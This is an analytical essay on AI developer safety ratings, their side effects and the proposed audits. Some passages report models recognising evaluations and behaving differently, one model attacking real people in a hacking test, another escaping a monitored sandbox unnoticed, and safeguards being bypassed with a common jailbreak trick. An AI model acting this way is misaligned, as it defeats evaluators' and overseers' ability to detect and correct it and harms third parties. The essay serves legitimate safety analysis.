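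A developer that disclosed so much would still have done something useful. Outsiders can use the information to find faults, and the domain also covers reporting serious incidents to governments and supporting safety laws, which can burden a company more than publishing a document. The problem is that readers who see the overall grade rise will probably conclude that the company's models have become less dangerous.

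### Models that recognise tests

A rater can rely less on companies' documents by testing their models, but some models now recognise the tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, examines new models before release. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many properties that help people catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading it.

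A model can suspect a test and still behave normally. Anthropic's own audits come closer to measuring how suspicion affects behavior, because its investigators used tools that read a model's internal activity. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that awareness of the test shaped a concrete choice in 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

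Comparisons between companies can mislead if some models recognise when they are being tested. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model misbehaves in 10% of tasks, whether or not it is in a test. Another misbehaves in 15% of real tasks, but it recognises half of all tests and behaves perfectly in those. It will misbehave in only 7.5% of test tasks and look safer than the first model. The result is the same as if the developer had gamed the tests, although it may have done nothing dishonest.

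A model that believes it is being tested can also look more dangerous than it would be in use, because it may be careless when it thinks nothing is real. During one of AISI's hacking evaluations in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. This only partly excuses the model, because it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model believes it is in a simulation, and a bad test result is now more informative to a rater than a good one.

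AISI's findings also weaken the evidence that a company can control its models by monitoring them. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that developers typically use one AI model to watch another. The AI Safety Index gives credit for such monitoring. AISI tested whether models could escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what they can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI had turned off the model's safeguards, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. Still, a company could earn the same credit for a monitor as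 it did a year ago, even though the monitor now catches less.

### Can a C+ reassure anyone?

A ranking would give false reassurance if someone took first place as proof that a company is safe enough and became less careful as a result. The way the institute presents its results makes this easier. The first key finding in its July 2026 report is that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind "stay on top". The finding that existential safety is the weakest domain across the industry comes seventh. A company could accurately quote the first finding in an advertisement and leave out the seventh.

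The overall grade also makes Anthropic's weakness in existential safety harder to see. Anthropic received a C+ overall, which is a passing grade at an American university, but a D+ for existential safety. Its overall grade would still be a C+ if the experts had given it an F in that area.

The public does not seem reassured about the industry. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in September 2026, two months after the index came out, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). But people who distrust AI companies in general may still be reassured about the one with the best grade. A hospital can sensibly use the index to choose Anthropic over xAI, but it would be falsely reassured if it then skipped its own checks because it had bought from the top-graded company.

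A researcher with doubts about working on advanced AI might also join the top-rated developer because its grade seems to resolve those doubts, and a lawmaker might cite that grade as a reason not to regulate. These are conjectures, although President Trump's use of America's first place in pandemic preparedness shows that politicians will quote a rank without its caveats. To test the effect on customers, researchers could show corporate buyers Anthropic's rank, add the D+ for a random half of them, and ask them all how much testing they would do before using the product.

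### When the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a risk

The clearest recent example of a damaging label for an AI developer is the Pentagon's 2026 designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions, citing concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and had lost its contract. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but in September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. That ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

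The effect on customers is hard to interpret, because an official designation has legal consequences that a grade from a non-profit does not. A defence contractor that stops using Claude may be following the rules. Customers would be stigmatising the company only if they had no military business and left because of the label. Wired reported that Anthropic's executives told a court the dispute could cost the company billions of dollars, but a company suing over a label has good reason to emphasise the damage.

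Some people reacted the opposite way. Within days of the Pentagon's announcement, Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's US App Store, according to CNBC. It had been climbing the chart for weeks, so the dispute was probably not the only reason. But people who distrust a rater, or admire the conduct it condemns, may reward the company it names.

Raters can also reach opposite verdicts on the same conduct. The Future of Life Institute now considers companies' limits on military use. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a risk after it refused to loosen its limits, whereas the institute's experts thought those limits were too weak and criticised the company's "questionable military engagements". Customers cannot judge from either label how risky Anthropic is unless they know what the rater was worried about.

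### Official warnings about Chinese models

American officials have also published unfavourable evaluations of Chinese models. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

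The warnings do not seem to have driven customers away from Chinese models in general. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two committees in the US House of Representatives reported that American startups and large companies were adopting the models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customise, according to The Record. Adoption might have been even faster without the warnings. But for many businesses, low prices evidently outweigh any stigma, and these businesses can also run the models on their own computers and add safeguards.

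A customer who rejects DeepSeek because of the test is not stigmatising it, but a customer who also rejects Z.ai, another Chinese developer, without looking at its results is stigmatising Z.ai. The rater's motives also matter, because the American government wants American companies to win this market. The Future of Life Institute tries to reduce national bias by giving its experts a summary of Chinese regulations, so that they don't judge Chinese companies by American habits of publishing policies. All three Chinese companies still got a D- or an F.

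### Would a bad grade drive away safety staff?

A bad safety grade could be self-fulfilling if it drove away the people a company needs in order to improve. Safety researchers might refuse to work there, and outside testers might refuse to help. If cautious customers also left, those who remained would care less about safety, and the company would have less commercial reason to invest in it.

Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or their relations with regulators. They see this as a benefit because the fear of losing recruits gives a company a reason to reform, but a company that doesn't reform may lose them.

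xAI would be the most obvious candidate. The institute found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team and recommended that it build one. A researcher who reads this next to an F may well apply elsewhere. However, the lack of a team helped to cause the F, so a continuing lack would not show that the grade had put anyone off.

Bad grades may not drive away many safety staff. AI safety is a small field in which researchers can ask friends and former colleagues what a company is like, so they may learn little from a published grade. Some may even prefer a company with a weak team because they could make more difference there. The effect is therefore a conjecture, but it would be easy to test. Researchers could show safety specialists identical job advertisements, add the company's grade for a random half of them, and compare how many in each group would apply.

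### Could ratings speed up the race?

AI companies are racing when each skimps on safety for fear that another will release a more powerful model first. A rating could slow the race if customers rewarded careful companies, because delaying a release for testing would then do less harm to a company's business. It could also make the race worse by convincing a careful company that its rivals are reckless.

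Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer cares only about preventing a catastrophe. Two more months of testing would cut the risk from its own model by 2 percentage points, but would make a rival 20 percentage points more likely to take the lead. If the developer thinks a rival in the lead would add 5 points of risk, the delay adds 0.2 × 5 = 1 point and removes 2, so the developer keeps testing. If the rival gets an F and the developer therefore thinks it would add 15 points, the delay adds 3 points and still removes only 2, so the developer releases its model without the extra testing.

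In this example, early release is the right choice if the rival really is that dangerous. The rating does harm if it exaggerates the difference between the two developers, for instance because the rater cannot tell the rival's secrecy from carelessness. It may also do harm if the rival reasons the same way and cuts its own testing.

Some companies cited competitors when they weakened their promises to pause, and Stelling and colleagues found that several safety frameworks measure risk relative to competitors. But companies watch their rivals closely even without ratings, so ratings may not have contributed to either practice.

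A more reliable rating might help companies slow down together. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing the development of the most advanced AI, but only if companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. A rater with inside access could supply some of that verification, but current raters don't have that access. It is still unknown whether ratings speed up the race or slow it down.

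### Overall grades and minimum standards

The institute already uses absolute standards, but a company may dismiss them as impossible to meet. Stelling and colleagues offer a second benchmark, which is the score a company would get if it copied the best existing promises. For risk governance, that score would be 75%, while the median company gets 20%. But if the leader weakens its framework, the benchmark falls and every other company appears closer to it.

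The institute could also stop publishing an overall grade, so that better information sharing would no longer look like better safety. But journalists could average the six grades themselves, and some might not report on a rating without a winner.

A third option is to cap a company's overall grade when it does badly in a critical domain. The effect depends on how strict the cap is. The table applies two possible rules to the July 2026 grades.

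| Company | Published grade | At most one letter above the company's lowest grade | No higher than its grade for existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

The mild rule would change only Meta's grade. The strict rule would stop anyone from presenting a C+ as a sign that a company can control advanced AI. But it would also give six of the nine companies an overall grade of F, which none of them could raise by protecting whistleblowers or testing their models better. It would be simpler to print the existential safety grade next to the overall one, in the same type size.

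### Openness, practice and uncertainty

A rater could give one score for what a company discloses and another for what the evidence shows it does, and write "unknown" where there is no evidence. xAI could then raise its openness score without seeming to have made its models safer. However, much of the second score would be "unknown" at first. Companies with bad practices would also prefer "unknown" to an F, so the rater would have to clearly lower a company's openness score for not disclosing information.

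Stating the uncertainty in the scores would show which differences between companies are meaningful. The institute keeps its experts' individual grades secret, but it could publish their spread without naming anyone. Suppose that in each domain five experts gave a company B, B, C, C and D. The average would be 2.2, with a standard error of about 0.37. If errors in the six domains were independent, the overall score would have a standard error of about 0.15, and two companies would need to be about 0.4 points apart for the difference to be convincing. Anthropic's lead of 0.38 over OpenAI would be slightly too small. Among neighbouring companies, only the gaps on either side of Meta would be large enough.

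The true margin of error may be smaller, because an expert who is strict with everyone lowers both companies' scores and leaves the gap between them unchanged. Publishing a margin of error would also give badly rated companies an excuse, since a company that failed by 0.05 points could correctly say that it might have passed.

### Independence and the right of reply

The institute should not reward companies for answering its own survey. If the experts gave all ten indicators for information sharing equal weight, a full mark for answering would add 0.4 points to a company's score in that domain and about 0.07 to its overall score. xAI, which failed by 0.05 points, could then have raised its F to a D- by answering the survey.

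If the institute dropped this indicator, fewer companies might answer, and the experts would have less information. It could instead list the companies that refused and count the missing answers against them where they matter, such as under whistleblowing. Another organisation could take over the rating from the institute, which campaigns on AI, but there are few independent experts. Two of the seven experts on the institute's panel, Stuart Russell and Robert Trager, also signed an open letter on how outsiders should evaluate AI companies, as did the heads of SaferAI and Artificial Analysis, which publish their own ratings.

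Private notice before publication would let companies correct mistakes, but it would also give them a chance to influence the text. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release under an unpaid agreement. METR (2026) discloses that METR drafted the summary of its findings, Anthropic could then review and edit it, and METR approved the final version. Readers cannot tell whether Anthropic softened anything. A rater could avoid this doubt by keeping control of its own text and printing the company's reply beside it. Notice also delays publication, and a grade that is two months late may describe a model the company has already replaced.

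### What the White House accord's auditors could add

The raters' biggest problem is that they cannot check what companies tell them, and audits could solve it. On 29 September 2026 the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers that each company should have, which are internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor who assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding.

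An auditor with enough access could answer questions that the institute's experts could not. For example, the experts could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind can stop a release without executives' agreement. They also recommended that OpenAI end its leaders' power to override its Safety Advisory Group. An auditor could read meeting minutes to find out whether anyone has ever stopped a release, or whether executives have ever overruled people who wanted to. Auditors could also check how well a company protects its models from theft, and whether it ran dangerous-capability tests that it never reported.

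None of this will help a rater or the public unless someone publishes it, and under the four layers the auditors report only to the company's board. The audits are also narrow. According to The Straits Times, auditors will assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. A model built to help with hacking could therefore pass one.

The companies later agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). There is no deadline for finishing an audit. If each company writes its own standards, a clean audit at one may mean something quite different from a clean audit at another.

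Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that the accord does not specify who may carry out an audit, what makes an auditor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Customers might also mistake a favourable report on a narrow question for an endorsement of the whole system. The gaps in the accord are real, though Desai runs a company that sells such audits and would gain from stricter rules about who may perform them.

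The open letter that Russell and Trager signed, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), proposes ways to fill these gaps. Its more than 100 signatories say that no AI company should own an evaluator or tie the evaluator's pay to its findings. They say evaluators should have the same access as a company's senior risk staff and protection from retaliation. Evaluators should also be free to publish their findings, after a limited time in which the company can remove only such things as trade secrets and private data. Companies may resist, since every outsider with that much access could leak their secrets.

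Even a short public statement would be useful if it named the auditor and described what the auditor examined, what the auditor could not examine and what problems the auditor found. Raters could then mark each piece of evidence as audited or unaudited. But only five of the nine companies in the index are among the signatories, counting xAI, for which Elon Musk signed. Unless Mistral and the three Chinese developers hired their own auditors, they would look worse partly because nobody had audited them.

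Audits may not remain voluntary. Three American states have begun to lay the groundwork for outside audits of the most advanced models, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by the campaign group Transparency Coalition. Another difficulty is that AI systems are developing faster than the techniques for evaluating them, as Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*. Even an honest auditor with full access can still be misled by a model that recognises it is being tested.

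### Should raters publish at all?

The main argument for publishing safety ratings is that without them, people have to rely on what AI companies say about themselves. Ratings let employees, customers and lawmakers see when a competitor already does what a company calls impractical. They also leave a record, which makes it harder for companies to drop promises unnoticed.

Some of the worst side effects of other rankings are also less likely with AI developers. Depositors can ruin a bank in a day, but an AI company's customers usually need weeks or months to switch suppliers. There is no obvious equivalent of the migrants who had to pay more to send money home because of their government's failures, although a company's employees and business customers could suffer for decisions they did not make.

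Safety grades for AI developers look more precise than the evidence behind them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety checked its crash ratings against deaths on the road, but nobody can check grades for existential safety against outcomes. A ranking may also distract people from whether any company is safe enough. If lawmakers then left the matter to customers, even a correct ranking would have done harm.

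The case for publishing seems stronger than the case for secrecy. Several of these harms arise because people read the overall grade as a measure of danger, and a rater can discourage that reading without hiding its evidence. Secrecy would withhold information from everyone except the companies, which already know more than the rater. The main exception is a flaw that others could exploit, such as a reliable way to get weapon instructions from a model. A rater that finds one should tell the developer first and publish once the developer has had time to fix it.

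This judgement assumes that little depends on the grades. If a government awarded contracts only to developers with at least a C, the 0.33 points a developer can gain through disclosure could be worth billions of dollars, and companies would have a strong reason to disclose before doing anything about existential safety. A government that wants to tie money to a rating should therefore wait until auditors have checked the evidence, and should use the grade for each domain instead of the average.
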